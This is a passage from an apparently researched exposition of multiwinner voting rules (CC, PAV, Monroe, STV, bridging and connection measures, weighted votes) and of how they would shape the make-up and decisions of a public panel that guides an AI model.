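Wide ballots also leave the extremes without seats under PAV and other Thiele rules. If a candidate is closer to the end of the line than the approval distance, everyone who approves them also approves a candidate exactly that distance from the end. The second candidate also has supporters further in, so electing the first instead never gives a higher score under any of these rules.

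### Simulated elections

In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) tested seven voting rules that use ranked ballots on simulated elections with two issues. Voters and candidates were points on a plane, and each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. For each rule and each of four distributions, they ran 10,000 elections with 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats, and plotted where the winners stood. Voters and candidates always came from the same distribution.

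Under those conditions, we calculate that CC with Borda points will be close to proportional, and the simulation results are broadly consistent with this. Each member would represent ten voters if the constituencies were equal, and about 80 per cent of CC's members represented between seven and thirteen. CC and Monroe's rule produced very similar maps. CC doesn't always produce nearly equal constituencies, though. Faliszewski and Talmon also simulated elections with other kinds of preferences, and in some of them constituency sizes fell exponentially from the largest to the smallest.

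The researchers also counted the winners in each quarter of the map and calculated the variance of the four counts. It averaged between 0.74 and 0.87 for CC and Monroe's rule, and between 0.99 and 1.15 for STV. Filling 20 seats by lot would give 3.75, so all three rules spread their seats much more evenly than a lottery would. However, an even spread over four quarters doesn't prove that a panel is proportional.

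When voters and candidates are spread evenly over a square or a disc, the CC maps show a dark band near the edge, where winners were frequent, and a paler band further in. Elkind and colleagues explain that candidates near the edge win more often because they have fewer close rivals. The paler band appears because CC rarely seats two candidates who are close together. They regard this as a hidden bias against certain candidates.

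This bias disadvantages candidates in particular places, but it need not give the ends too many seats. If voters and candidates are spread evenly along a line, our formula for Borda points, adjusted for the missing candidates beyond each end, puts the members of a three-seat panel 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the way along. Over repeated elections, winners would cluster around those three points and appear as bands on a map, but each third of the line would still have one seat. The bands were more visible with ten seats than with 20, though the researchers warn that their observations may not carry over to very small panels.

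Two other rules in the study show the two kinds of distortion more clearly. One is *HarmonicBorda*, which applies PAV's weights to Borda points, counting each voter's favourite member in full. It spread its seats fairly evenly over the central area and ignored candidates with extreme opinions. The first version of the study (2017) wrongly presented these results as PAV's, and the 2019 version corrects this.

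In *bloc voting*, each voter names as many candidates as there are seats, and the most-named candidates win. Many city councils use something like it. When most voters and candidates were near the middle, bloc voting seated people from a ring around the middle more often than people from the middle itself. Central candidates had the most voters around them, but they also had the most rivals and took votes from one another. None of the other six rules had this effect.

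*An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections* (Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with approval ballots, for rules including PAV and approval CC. Each map combines 2,000 elections, each with 100 voters, 100 candidates and ten seats. CC covered the range of views fairly evenly.

PAV's results depended heavily on how voters decided whom to approve. In one setting, 70 per cent of voters and candidates clustered around one point and 30 per cent around another. When every voter had to approve exactly the ten nearest candidates, PAV took fewer members from the middle of the larger cluster, where many voters were. This distortion shrank or disappeared when voters approved everyone within a fixed distance. When each voter approved a random number of candidates between 1 and 100, PAV's maps for the square looked identical to HarmonicBorda's,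 so approving many candidates again left the extremes without seats. Godziszewski and colleagues conclude that elections should not require voters to approve a fixed number of candidates.

They also found a case in which PAV seated nobody from a visible area between the two clusters' centres. In this case, voters approved candidates from the larger cluster if they were within a distance of 1, and candidates from the smaller cluster if they were within 1.5. The gap disappeared when the researchers swapped the two distances. They suggest the gap arose because there were too few broadly appealing candidates to satisfy voters on the far side of the larger cluster, and these voters were numerous enough to elect candidates closer to themselves. CC's maps were similar in both cases.

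So PAV can also leave the centre empty outside the calculation above. But this happened only with particular ballots, and the same voters and candidates gave a panel without a gap when the approvals changed.

### Centrist and evenly spaced panels

A developer who worries about giving the ends of the line too many seats could instead choose the panel by majority comparisons. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) considers an odd number of voters with single-peaked or single-crossing rankings, and calls the top k candidates in the majority ranking the *centrist* panel. For any member and any candidate left off the panel, a majority of voters prefers the member.

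The alternative is a panel spaced evenly by voters rather than by distance. With n voters lined up from left to right and k seats to fill, it seats the favourites of voters about n/(k+1) places apart. In one example, 15 voters elect four members from candidates a to k. From left to right, the voters' favourites are a, a, b, c, c, d, d, f, g, h, h, i, j, j and k. The centrist panel is {c,d,e,f}, the top four candidates of the median (eighth) voter, and it includes e even though e is nobody's favourite. The evenly spaced panel takes the favourites of voters 3, 6, 9 and 12, which gives {b,d,g,i}. Because each step passes the same number of voters, seats on a large panel of this kind are proportional to the population, as under Monroe's rule.

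Evenly spaced panels satisfy *local stability*, a counterpart of justified representation for rankings, which means that no group of more than n/(k+1) voters prefers the same unseated candidate to every member. When preferences are single-peaked, only voters who stand between the two voters whose favourites got neighbouring seats can prefer an unseated candidate between those members to both of them. Everyone further left prefers the left-hand member, and everyone further right prefers the right-hand one. Even spacing leaves at most n/(k+1) voters in between, which is too few to violate local stability.

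The two ideals can conflict even with seven voters and two seats. Suppose three voters rank the candidates abc and four rank them cba. The evenly spaced panel is {a,c}, but four of the seven voters prefer b to a. The centrist panel is {b,c}, but three of the seven, more than a third, prefer a to both of its members.

The majority's objection to {a,c} fails if we count only each voter's best member of the panel, because the four voters who prefer b to a already have their favourite, c. By that count, {a,c} beats {b,c} by 14 Borda points to 11. If we add up the points for both members, {b,c} wins by 15 to 14.

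The name "centrist" is also misleading when the public is split. Aziz and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters choosing ten of 20 candidates. Of these voters, 501 rank the candidates in one order and 499 in the reverse order. The centrist panel is the majority's ten favourites, all from one half of the line, and includes none of the minority's ten favourites. An evenly spaced panel would have members from both sides. So majority comparisons keep a panel in the middle only if the median voter is in the middle, and a developer who chose this method to avoid polarisation could end up with a one-sided panel.

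### Who stands for a seat

Most of these results assume that the candidates resemble the voters, but a panel that shapes an AI model may have to draw on volunteers, who might not. Suppose the public splits 10, 80 and 10 per cent, but people at the ends volunteer so much more readily that the volunteers split 40, 20 and 40. Under CC with Borda points, each bloc's seats are proportional to the square root of pc, its share of the public times its share of the volunteers, so the blocs get 25, 50 and 25 per cent of the seats. Each end bloc then has two and a half times its proportional share, even if every voter ranks the volunteers honestly.

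Two changes would reduce this effect. The developer could measure positions directly and score by distance. The number of volunteers in each bloc would then not affect the result, as long as there were enough everywhere along the line. CC would return to 21, 59 and 21, and Monroe's rule would give 10, 80 and 10. The developer could also invite candidates by lot from the public, which would make c equal to p if everyone accepted.

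The rules differ in how they represent voters in a part of the line where no candidate stands. Suppose 30 per cent of the voters are further right than the rightmost candidate. That candidate is the nearest to all of them, so under CC one seat serves them as well as any number could. Monroe's rule has to give them 30 per cent of the seats, and it fills these with the candidates furthest to the right. PAV does much the same if these voters approve several candidates near that end. Under Monroe's rule or PAV, the panel then looks overfilled at the right end of the range of candidates, but these members are the closest the panel can get to representing the voters proportionally.

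Elkind and colleagues saw this pattern in a small experiment in which the candidates' square and the voters' square only partly overlapped. STV and Monroe's rule put extra seats in the corner of the candidates' square nearest to most of the voters, while CC mainly covered the overlap. In a similar test by Godziszewski and colleagues, which used approval ballots, PAV seated more candidates from the corner near the voters when voters approved every candidate within a random distance than when they approved a random number of the nearest candidates.

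Whether the ends are overfilled also depends on where the voters are, and the same people can be placed differently depending on the survey question used. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, use the Cooperative Election Survey, which asks more than 50,000 Americans about their politics. An earlier study by Atkinson and colleagues had placed respondents on a line by how strongly they identified with a party. In most states this gave two peaks, with much of the population near the ends. McCune and colleagues instead used a question about how liberal or conservative people considered themselves, and found three peaks, one in the middle. Few respondents called themselves "somewhat" liberal or "somewhat" conservative.

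They don't claim that either picture is accurate, and they note that a strong Democrat may not be far to the left and that someone who rejects both parties may not be a centrist. A panel with hardly anyone in the middle would mirror the public on the first measure but have an empty centre on the second.

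## Panels that connect voters, and what this costs in proportionality

A panel's support can also be polarised, with voters divided into camps that share no representative, even if the seats match the public's opinions along the line. Dong and colleagues worry that a broadly moderate society could end up with a parliament far more divided than itself, and they propose measuring how well a panel links its voters.

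Their first example has four voters and four seats:

| Voter | Approval set |
|---|---|
| 1 | {w,x,p} |
| 2 | {y,z,p} |
| 3 | {w,x,q} |
| 4 | {y,z,q} |

On the panel {w,x,y,z}, voters 1 and 3 share two members and voters 2 and 4 share the other two, but no member has supporters in both camps. The panel {w,y,p,q} connects the camps because voters 1 and 2 both approve p, and voters 3 and 4 both approve q. The standard rules don't distinguish between these panels. Every voter approves two members of each, so both panels get 6 points under PAV and 4 under CC, the highest possible scores. The method of equal shares can return either.

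These ballots fit a circle but not a line. On a line, PAV can prefer a panel that splits the voters, rather than merely tie. Suppose four voters approve {f,g}, {f,g,h}, {h,i,j} and {i,j}, and there are again four seats. The panel {f,g,i,j} gives each voter two members and scores 6. Any panel that includes h, the only candidate with supporters on both sides, scores 5.83. PAV therefore chooses {f,g,i,j}, although {f,g,h,i} connects the voters and is also in the core.

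The previous section's example of wide approval ballots has the same defect on a larger scale, because PAV puts half the panel at the one-quarter mark and half at the three-quarter mark. Voters in each half of the public approve only the members in their own half. An evenly spaced panel of 20 would link the whole public.

### Direct and indirect links

Dong and colleagues define two measures. *PAIRS* is the number of pairs of voters who approve a common panel member. *CONS* also counts pairs linked indirectly, through a chain of voters in which each neighbouring pair approves a common member. In the four-voter example, {w,x,y,z} scores 2 on both measures, while {w,y,p,q} scores 4 on PAIRS and 6, the maximum, on CONS.

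A panel can split voters into separate groups, lowering CONS, without any change in PAIRS. For example, voters 1 to 6 might sit in order around a table, with each pair of neighbours sharing one candidate. A panel of these six candidates links six pairs directly and all 15 pairs when chains are included, so PAIRS is 6 and CONS is 15. If candidates shared by voters 2 and 6 and by voters 3 and 5 replace those shared by voters 2 and 3 and by voters 5 and 6, PAIRS is still 6. But voters 1, 2 and 6 are now linked only to each other, as are voters 3, 4 and 5, so CONS falls to 6.

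The measures also differ in how much a new member adds. Under PAIRS and CC, a candidate never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller one, but under CONS it can. In the same example, the candidate shared by voters 2 and 3 adds two pairs to a panel that already links voters 1 and 2. If the panel also links voters 3 and 4, the same candidate adds four pairs, because it connects both voters in the first pair to both voters in the second.

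Neither measure detects overfilled ends. In the running example, {b,c,d} and {a,c,e} each score 45 on both PAIRS and CONS. Candidate c alone links the ten voters in the middle, who form 45 pairs, and no panel can link the voters at the ends because nobody else approves a or e, so every panel with c gets the same score. Both measures do give a lower score, 20, to {a,b,d}, which is in the core but splits the middle into two camps of five. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a more general weakness: if everybody approves some candidate, any panel with that candidate gets the maximum score. They suggest refining the measures to account for how strong each link is or how long the chains are.

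### Finding the most connected panel

Maximising either measure is NP-hard in general. Dong and colleagues show this using the standard problem of deciding whether r triples from a given list can cover each of 3r items exactly once.

For PAIRS, each item becomes two voters, and each triple becomes a candidate approved by the six voters for its items. Each candidate therefore links 15 pairs of voters. If two triples share an item, their candidates both link the two voters for that item, and that pair counts only once. A panel of r members can therefore link 15r pairs only if its triples don't overlap, and such triples solve the puzzle. One voter per item wouldn't be enough, because two triples with a single item in common would share a voter but no pair.

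The construction for CONS has one voter per item, plus an extra voter who approves every candidate. This extra voter links all the voters who approve at least one panel member. So r members connect the whole electorate exactly when their triples cover all the items.

Both problems become tractable on a line, even for voter-candidate interval profiles, where a voter approves a candidate if their intervals overlap. The first step is to remove *dominated* candidates. Candidate x dominates candidate y if all of y's supporters and at least one other voter approve x. Replacing y with x on a panel never lowers PAIRS or CONS. In the running example, c dominates b and d.

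Removing the dominated candidates always leaves a candidate-interval profile, because each voter approves consecutive candidates when they are ordered by the midpoints of their intervals. Suppose instead that a voter approves two candidates but not one between them, and say the skipped candidate's midpoint is to the voter's right. The approved candidate beyond it has a midpoint at least as far away, yet its interval reaches back to the voter. That interval therefore extends further at both ends than the skipped candidate's, so the skipped candidate was dominated and would already have been removed.

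PAIRS then reduces to CC, with each pair of voters treated as one voter who approves whatever both of them approve. The overlap of two unbroken stretches is also unbroken, so the left-to-right method for CC works without changes. However, the list of voters is much longer, since 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs.

CONS needs a new calculation because the number of pairs a member adds depends on the size of the camp it joins. The algorithm records the rightmost member so far, the number of seats filled, and the number of voters in the rightmost member's camp. If that camp has x voters, and the next member shares a supporter with the rightmost one and brings in g new voters, the new voters form gx pairs with the existing camp and g(g−1)/2 pairs among themselves. If the two members share no supporter, the new one starts a separate camp. In the profile with candidates f to j, f connects one pair,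 h adds two pairs by bringing voter 3 into a camp of two, and i adds three by bringing voter 4 into a camp of three, for a total of 6. Choosing 20 of 1,000 volunteers who vote on one another requires a table with about 20 million entries.

### Sharing the seats between two aims

A developer will probably want a panel to be proportional as well as connected. Dong and colleagues study how much of both a panel can always achieve. A panel has a share α of PAIRS if it reaches at least α times the best possible PAIRS score. It has a share β of EJR if it meets the EJR guarantee for groups 1/β times as large as EJR normally requires. With half of EJR, a group needs two quotas of voters for each seat it claims.

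Splitting the seats gives both guarantees at once, apart from rounding. Suppose half the seats go to each aim:

- For proportionality, run the method of equal shares with half the usual budget. It fills at most half the seats and satisfies half of EJR.
- For connection, take the best PAIRS panel and add its members one at a time, noting how many new pairs each brings. The more productive half of the members bring at least half of the pairs. Each of them would bring at least as many to a smaller panel, so this half alone reaches half of the best score.

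The same argument works for any split, so every profile has a panel with shares α and β that add up to 1. Dong and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more.

A 20-seat example shows where the conflict comes from. There are 400 voters, so the quota is 20 voters per seat. Half of the voters form ten separate blocs of 20, each with its own candidate. Another 60 voters, the hub, all approve the same 20 other candidates. Each hub candidate also has seven supporters outside the hub who approve nobody else.

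A bloc's candidate links only the 190 pairs of voters inside that bloc. After the first hub candidate, each additional one adds 441 pairs by linking seven more voters to the hub and to one another. The panel with the most links therefore consists of all 20 hub candidates and links 10,590 pairs. But each bloc is large enough to fill a quota and its voters share a candidate, so EJR requires the panel to include all ten bloc candidates. Only ten seats then remain for hub candidates, and the panel links 8,080 pairs, or 76 per cent of the maximum.

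The proof enlarges this construction. Each bloc has x voters, the hub has x³, and the panel has about x⁴ seats. Each hub candidate also has one further supporter. There are slightly fewer than βx⁴ blocs, each just large enough to claim a seat under a share β of EJR, so bloc candidates fill almost exactly a share β of the panel. Each bloc candidate links about x²/2 pairs of voters, while each hub candidate adds x³. As x grows, the blocs' links become negligible, and PAIRS falls to a share 1 − β of its maximum. Because each bloc claims only one seat, the result holds even for justified representation, the weakest of the standards discussed earlier. The same limit applies if approval voting or CC scores replace EJR.

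One-dimensional opinions don't remove this conflict. If the bloc candidates come first on the line and the hub candidates after them, every hub voter approves one unbroken stretch and everyone else approves a single candidate, so the profile is candidate-interval. It isn't voter-interval, because the hub would have to be next to 20 different groups of voters. The bound therefore doesn't show whether PAIRS and EJR conflict as badly on voter-interval profiles.

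For CONS, Dong and colleagues prove a steeper bound that does cover voter-interval profiles. A rule that guarantees a share β of EJR can guarantee at most (1 − β)² of the best CONS score. The proof uses a chain of voters instead of a hub, and each neighbouring pair in the chain shares one candidate. Half of the chain's candidates connect only about half of its voters, who form only about a quarter of the pairs.

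This conflict is already severe on a small panel. Suppose there are again ten blocs of 20 voters, along with a chain of 21 groups of nine voters and a candidate for each neighbouring pair of groups. If the chain's candidates took all 20 seats, they would connect 189 voters, or 17,766 pairs. EJR again gives ten seats to the blocs. The remaining ten connect at most 99 chain voters, so the total, including pairs within the blocs, is at most 6,751 pairs, or 38 per cent of 17,766. These ballots are both candidate-interval and voter-interval, and even fit a line on which all voters have the same approval radius.

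On a voter-interval profile with an even number of seats, some panel always has a quarter of the best CONS score and half of EJR, which is the most the bound allows. The proof starts from a panel with the best CONS score and divides it into runs of members whose supporters overlap. If a run with an even number of members is cut in the middle, one half connects more than half of the run's voters, and therefore at least a quarter of its pairs. The proof takes runs with an odd number of members two at a time and puts the spare seat where it connects more pairs. This uses half of the seats, and the method of equal shares fills the rest. For general profiles, the exact trade-off is unknown.

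### Worst cases and real elections

A bound of this kind describes the worst possible profile, which for PAIRS is far from anything a developer would meet. In theory, full EJR can leave a panel with almost none of the best PAIRS score, but in the construction from the proof, the panel still gets 19 per cent of it even with 10,000 seats and 100,000 voters. Dong and colleagues think it plausible that realistic data allow much better trade-offs, though they didn't test this.

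Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025) give some indirect evidence in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*. They took ballots from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on local projects, and treated them as elections in which half of the candidates win. In 56 of 360 elections, at most 5 per cent of all possible panels satisfied EJR+, a slightly stronger version of EJR. In many others, most panels satisfied it. Even where few panels qualified, those panels differed widely. In 189 of the 269 elections for which the software finished, two panels with no member in common both satisfied EJR+.

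Proportionality often leaves a wide choice of panels, so a developer could pick one that connects voters better. But Boehmer and colleagues didn't measure how well panels connect voters, and two very different proportional panels may both divide the voters. The researchers also found that the share of panels that are proportional can jump when the number of seats changes by one, so their results for panels of half the candidates may not carry over to a panel of 20 from 1,000 volunteers.

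We can also judge the bounds by how polarised real electorates are. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) measure how similar the ballots are across the whole electorate, then sort the voters into the two most like-minded groups they can find and measure similarity again within each. The polarisation index is the increase in similarity. It is 1 for two equal camps with nothing in common, 0.5 for three such camps and 0.33 for four. Most of the real elections they examined had very low polarisation. It was among the lowest in ballots from Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's comments, while French presidential elections were relatively polarised.

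This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the profiles that establish the bounds consist mostly of many small blocs, which the polarisation index hardly registers. If 60 voters each approve a different candidate, polarisation is only 0.02, while the corresponding index of diversity is 0.97. Real elections tended to have much more diversity than agreement, and diversity was particularly high in participatory budgeting elections. High diversity is closer to the conditions under which connecting voters leaves fewer seats for proportional representation.

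A single number for a whole electorate can also obscure changes at particular points on the left–right line. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (2025) measures polarisation around a chosen point on that line. In one of its applications to American voters, the overall variance of opinions fell while polarisation around right-of-centre positions rose.

### Divisive candidates

A developer might try to keep divisive candidates off a panel instead of scoring whole panels. *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022) proposed a measure of divisiveness for policy proposals in the French and Brazilian presidential elections. The measure pairs a proposal with a rival, splits people by which of the two they prefer, and finds the difference between the proposal's average scores in the two groups. It then averages this difference over all rivals. A proposal's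 popularity, measured by how often it won its comparisons, accounted for little of the variation in divisiveness, less than 3 per cent in France and about 12 per cent in Brazil.

This measure does not account for group sizes, which can produce odd results. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one voter has the ranking cadfeb, four have badfec and five have bedfac. The most divisive candidates are b and c, with the maximum score of 1, because one voter ranks c first and b last while the other nine do the opposite. A developer who excluded divisive candidates would therefore exclude b, the favourite of nine voters out of ten. Weighting the measure by group size makes a and e the most divisive, since half the voters rank each of them second and the other half second to last. The paper relates this weighted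 version to a classic measure of polarisation by the economists Esteban and Ray.

The variance of a candidate's ranks is a simpler measure of divisiveness, but *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences* (Endriss, 2025) shows that it fails a mild test. Suppose two voters have the rankings abcde and badce, so they agree that e is last. Adding 120 voters, one for each possible ranking, shouldn't change which candidate is the most divisive, because together the new voters treat all five candidates alike. But e now has the highest rank variance, because both original voters rank it last, far from its new average rank. The paper also proves that no such measure can meet certain reasonable-looking requirements all at once.

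A better measure for individual candidates still wouldn't be enough to choose a panel. In the four-voter example, every candidate has exactly two supporters, and the dividing panel and the connecting panel both include w and y. Whether w and y help to divide the voters depends on the other members of the panel.

### Agreement across groups

Another approach, which researchers call *bridging*, selects candidates with support on both sides of a known divide. The simplest version sorts voters into groups and ranks candidates by their lowest approval rate in any group. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied this method to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Pol.is multiplies the groups' approval rates instead. On four Pol.is datasets, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the two scores track each other closely.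 It also tested whether vaguer statements get higher bridging scores, and found either no correlation or a negative one.

Bridging scores each candidate separately, while PAIRS and CONS score the panel as a whole. If we divide the running example's voters into the first six and the last six, five voters in each group approve c, so c scores 5/6. All the other candidates score 0, so bridging fills the first seat but leaves a tie for the other two. CONS can also give a high score to a chain of members even if none of them appeals to everybody.

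Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, infers the divide between users from their ratings. Users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate them. The system models each rating using an overall average, the rater's general leniency, the note's general helpfulness, and whether the rater and the note are on the same side of the opinion spectrum. Whether a note is published depends on its general helpfulness, which is high only if raters on both sides like the note.

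The result depends on which divide the system recognises. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second axis, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 per cent of those that were also neutral on the second axis, but only 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. X was not necessarily wrong to withhold the notes furthest from neutral, since the two-axis model also gives them low general helpfulness and some may be worse notes. But a one-axis model cannot show that raters at one end of the second axis support them. PAIRS and CONS avoid this problem because they work directly from the ballots, without groups or axes.

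Bridging can also conflict with proportionality. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give an example with three red users, three blue users and three comments to select. One red user and one blue user both support the same three comments, which have the best cross-group scores and take all three places. The other two red users agree on a comment of their own, as do the other two blue users. Each of these pairs is a full quota, but neither gets a comment selected. In this example the proportional panel is also more connected, because one bridging comment, one red comment and one blue comment would link at least three pairs of users, while the three bridging comments all link the same pair.

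Revel and colleagues therefore look for the highest-scoring set of comments among those that satisfy justified representation. On real comments about campus protests, this gave more people a comment they approved of without lowering the other measures of quality. A developer could treat connection the same way, by first fixing a standard of proportionality and then looking for the panel with the highest CONS score among those that meet it.

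## From the panel's make-up to its decisions

A panel with members at both ends of the opinion line need not make extreme decisions. In the running example, c is the middle member of both {a,c,e} and {b,c,d}. If each panel decides by majority vote how readily a model should refuse requests, and its members have single-peaked preferences, the median argument applies and both panels choose c's position. In the first panel, a and e could outvote c only by voting together, but they want to move the decision in opposite directions.

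### The panel's median and the public's

The distance between the panel's median member and the public's median therefore matters most for majority votes on a single line. Suppose that the number of seats to the left of every point on the line matches the voters' proportional share to within one seat. On a panel of 21, the median member has ten members to the left, so at most eleven seats' worth of voters (52.4 per cent) can be to the left of the median member. At least ten seats' worth (47.6 per cent) must be at or to the left of that position. The panel's median is within half a seat's worth of voters of the public's median for any odd number of seats, and within one seat's worth for an even number, where two members share the middle.

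Half a seat's worth of voters can still cover a long stretch of the line if few people are in the middle. On a panel of 21, half a seat represents 2.4 per cent of the public. In the middle of the line, that many voters span about 1 per cent of its length if the middle third holds 80 per cent of the public, but 8 per cent if the middle third holds only 10 per cent.

The version of CC that scores voters by distance allocates seats in proportion to the square root of voter density. This does not harm majority decisions when the public is symmetric. For example, if 10% of the public is on the left, 80% in the centre and 10% on the right, the panel's median is still in the centre.

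A lopsided public is different. The following calculation is our own. Suppose three blocs of equal width hold 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the voters, from left to right. CC gives them about 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the seats, so the majority of the public has a minority of the panel. The table shows what happens with 21 seats if suitable candidates are available everywhere:

| Rule | Seats for the three blocs | Voters to the left of the median member |
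|---|---|---|
| Monroe | 13, 6, 2 | 50% |
| CC, total distance | 10, 7, 4 | 62% |
| CC, total squared distance | 9, 7, 5 | 66% |
| CC, largest distance | 7, 7, 7 | 75% |

Under all three versions of CC, the median member comes from the second bloc. Adding seats doesn't solve the problem, because the percentages stay roughly the same. With only two blocs of equal width, the median member would come from the majority, since the larger bloc also has the larger square root. CC with Borda points also avoids the problem, provided the candidates are distributed like the voters.

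Jerrett and Anshelevich (2025), in *Low Cost, Fair, and Representative Committees in a Metric Space*, describe a much worse case with 1,000 people and 21 seats. In it, 980 people share one position, and the other 20 are some distance away, close together but at slightly different positions. CC gives the 980 one seat and each of the 20 a seat, because this brings the total distance to zero. The 20, who make up two per cent of the public, would then win every majority vote.

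They propose a rule against such over-representation. If ℓ members are all within a distance D of one another, more than ℓ − 1 quotas of voters must be within D of them. The 20 members in the example would need more than 19 quotas nearby, but they have less than one. There is always a panel that satisfies both this condition and a standard of proportionality.

Jerrett and Anshelevich also argue that when all members have equal votes, voters should care about their distance to every member, not just the nearest. If 51 per cent of the public are at one end of a line and 49 per cent at the other, the panel with the lowest total distance by that measure comes entirely from the larger camp. But a proportional panel of 21, with eleven members from the larger camp and ten from the smaller, would make the same decision on every question that divides the camps. The smaller camp gains from its ten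 seats only if the larger camp is divided or open to persuasion.

### Weighted votes

Chamberlin and Courant's own proposal, to give each member one vote for every voter they represent, fixes the square-root problem. In *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016) proved that if each voter's vote goes to the nearest member, the weighted median is always the member closest to the public's median, here called j. Every voter to the right of the public's median has either j or someone further right as their nearest member, so j and the members to the right hold at least half of the votes. By the same argument, j and the members to the left also hold at least half, so j is the weighted median. In the example with three blocs, the ten members from the majority bloc would cast about 60 per cent of the votes.

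Weights also make a panel drawn by lot more accurate. If the public is spread evenly along the line, we calculate that the median of 21 random members typically misses the public's median by about 10 per cent of the line's length without weights, and by about 3 per cent with them. According to *Strategic Proxy Voting on the Line* (2023), voters have no reason to cheat under the weighted median, because nobody can do better than by supporting the member nearest to them.

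A developer could also choose the members with weighted votes in mind. In *Representative Proxy Voting*, Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020) look for panels where each voter's favourite option is close to the nearest member's favourite, wherever the voter stands on the line. Under many voting rules, the result of the weighted vote is then similarly close to the result of a direct vote by the whole public. A computer can find the best such panel in polynomial time, without knowing where the voters are.

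The objection that large constituencies get too much power still applies. Betzler and colleagues mention a compromise in which a member's weight is the square root of the number of voters they represent. This would give the majority bloc in our example about 54 per cent of the votes, but it doesn't guarantee the right median in general. When the panel votes on many separate yes-or-no issues, full weights tend to give one member control of the decisions. Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert" and find that it improves decisions when the panel is small or people disagree a lot.

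### Votes on many separate issues

A panel that shapes an AI model will vote on many questions, and they may not all lie on one line. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, judges a panel by how often its decisions match what each voter wants. In the simplest version, each voter cares about one yes-or-no issue and approves exactly the candidates who agree with them on it. The best panel then depends on how the members decide:

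- If they decide by majority, a voter wins only when more than half of the members agree with them. The best panel gives such a majority to as many voters as possible.
- If a randomly chosen member decides each issue, every approved member improves a voter's chances equally, so approval voting is best.
- If a change needs unanimous support, one like-minded member can block it, which favours CC.

In the running example, majority decisions by {b,c,d} would satisfy ten of the twelve voters, since each of the ten approves two of the three members. Majority decisions by {a,c,e} would satisfy nobody, because each voter's one approved member would be outvoted two to one on the issue that voter cares about. So the complaint that a and e can outvote c is justified when the issues are separate, but not when every question lies on the same line.

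Skowron also simulated less clear-cut preferences. In one experiment, 500 voters and 500 candidates were spread evenly along a line and the panel had 51 seats. Each voter had an issue at their own position, and people further away were less likely to support it. Average satisfaction was almost the same whether the panel consisted of the highest-scoring candidates or was chosen by a sequential version of PAV or CC. But satisfaction was more even across the line under CC, while the other two panels favoured centrists. On real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, CC also had the highest total satisfaction.

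This is weaker evidence against PAV than it seems, because Skowron's voters didn't cast approval ballots. On the line, the simulation applied PAV's weights to scores based on distance, and on the PrefLib data it applied them to Borda points. The second version is HarmonicBorda, which left out candidates with extreme opinions in the simulations described earlier. CC's main weakness also doesn't show when the public's opinions are evenly spread, because the square root of an even density is also even.

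A centrist panel can decide better than a spread-out one. In Skowron's example, a third of the voters are on the left, a third in the centre and a third on the right. The left wants a left-wing proposal to pass and a right-wing one to fail, the right wants the opposite, and the centre cares only about passing a centrist proposal. Centrist panel members always support the centrist proposal and support each of the others with probability 1/2. Left-wing and right-wing panel members always vote with their own side on the two partisan proposals and support the centrist one with probability 1/2.

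With one member from each group, voters on the left and right get their way half the time, and voters in the centre three-quarters of the time. With three centrists, voters on the left and right still get their way half the time, and voters in the centre always do. The left and right members cancel each other out on the partisan proposals, so their only effect is that the centrist proposal may fail.

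In *Evaluating Committees for Representative Democracies*, Jaworski and Skowron ran larger simulations with 500 voters, 100 candidates, 100 issues and 31 seats. Voters ranked the candidates by how many issues they agreed on, and the panel decided each issue by majority. The researchers compared proportional rules such as STV with majoritarian ones such as *k-Copeland*, which seats the candidates who win the most head-to-head majority comparisons.

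- When the public formed two strongly polarised camps, or when opinions on different issues were unrelated, k-Copeland gave the highest total satisfaction.
- When there were three or more camps, or two less extreme ones, STV gave the highest total.
- When the measure of success also rewarded equal satisfaction among voters, STV did better even with two strongly polarised camps.

A greedy version of Monroe's rule gave almost the same results as STV. The paper reports no simulation results for CC or PAV, but it proves that CC can fail badly when there are two camps and each camp's members agree on everything. A camp with a single voter can get most of the seats and win every vote, because all panels that include every voter's favourite tie under CC.

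No rule based on rankings can always prevent bad decisions. Suppose a voter cares about three issues and each of the three panel members agrees with the voter on exactly one, a different one for each member. The voter then loses every vote two to one. If all three members had agreed with the voter on the same issue, the voter would have won that vote. The two panels look the same in the voter's ranking, because every member agrees with the voter equally often.

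Jaworski and Skowron begin their later paper on degressive proportionality with a similar worry. They point out that if a public split 60 to 40 elects a proportional panel, majority votes will satisfy almost only the larger group. Giving the smaller group extra seats does not necessarily change this. Square-root representation, for example, would give the groups 55 and 45 per cent of the seats, so the larger group would still win. Extra seats alter the result only if they take away the larger group's majority, as in our example with three blocs.

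### Guarantees without a line

When opinions don't fit a line, there may be no median to compare, but researchers can still measure distances between people's views. Kalayci, Kempe and Kher (2023), in *Proportional Representation in Metric Spaces and Low-Distortion Committee Selection*, study what a panel can guarantee if the developer sees rankings but not the distances behind them. They use the *Expanding Approvals Rule*. In the first round each voter supports only their first choice, in the second their first two choices, and so on. As soon as a quota of the remaining voters supports a candidate, that candidate gets a seat and those voters drop out.

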